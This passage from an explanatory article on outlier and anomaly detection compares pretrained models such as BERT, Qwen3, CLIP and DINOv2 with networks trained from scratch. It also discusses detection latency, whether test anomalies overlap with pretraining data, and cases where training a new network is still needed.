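For BERT, the outliers helped much more than the pretext task, and using both was best. The pretext task probably added little because BERT had already trained on the same kind of task with far more text. Averaging the features over the words of the text also recovered much of the gain from the outliers, without extra training.

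On CLINC150, even the smallest Qwen3 beat BERT with both signals, but on SST, BERT with outliers did better than the largest Qwen3 tested. The SST outliers come from different text collections, so training a network to tell one collection from another may prepare it especially well for this test. The comparison did not include Qwen3 trained with outliers, and its largest Qwen3 had four billion parameters, which is small for a language model in 2026. The results therefore don't show whether either signal would still help a stronger model.

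Detection adds little delay to a large language model. The model processes the whole prompt before it writes its first word, and a detector can use the features from that step to reject the prompt. ReSCOPED took about 5.4 milliseconds on a single consumer graphics card with the largest Qwen3 model.

### Test anomalies in the pretraining data

The main objection to these results is that the pretraining data may contain the test anomalies. CLIP's training data almost certainly includes frogs and trucks, so neither is new to a detector for horses that uses CLIP. A fair test of outlier exposure would not allow this overlap between training data and test anomalies. Zhang and colleagues left outlier exposure out of their ImageNet-1K comparison for this reason, but they still tested CLIP and DINOv2.

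Liznerski and colleagues themselves call the use of pretrained models at least questionable. But they note that CLIP's developers looked for overlap between the pretraining data and their test datasets, and found that removing the overlapping data lowered performance only insignificantly on average. Liznerski and colleagues take this as a sign that their own CLIP results reflect real generalisation.

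The reply makes it unlikely that CLIP does well by memorising particular test images, but the objection is also about classes. Removing copies of a test image of a frog leaves all the other images of frogs in the pretraining data. The analysis also measured performance on CLIP's own test tasks, not outlier detection. Barkley and colleagues report no check for overlap with DINOv3's pretraining data.

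If the outliers in deployment are everyday objects, pretraining on such objects will also help the deployed detector, so the benchmark is a reasonable guide. If they are new, such as a defect in a product that has just gone on sale, the benchmark may overstate the detector's performance. A builder can get a better estimate by testing with outliers that are unlikely to appear online.

### When training from scratch is still needed

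Some developers can't use a large pretrained model. Liznerski and colleagues mention hardware that only has room for a small network, and the security risk that attackers can study a public model's weights. It is also not obvious how to include a pretrained network in some detection methods, such as those based on probabilistic models or one-class networks designed to explain their decisions.

The data can also be a reason to train a new network. On handwritten digits, training from scratch beat CLIP, even when CLIP was fine-tuned, and sensor readings or unusual kinds of scan may differ even more from a public model's training data. But specialised images don't always require a new network. Pretrained features worked well on the factory defects, where using random photographs as outliers had failed.

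Liznerski and colleagues list very subtle differences between classes as another case. A pretrained model may represent two similar species or two stages of a disease almost identically if its training never required it to separate them. A builder can test for this before deciding, by treating one of two familiar, similar classes as the outlier and measuring how well the frozen features separate them.
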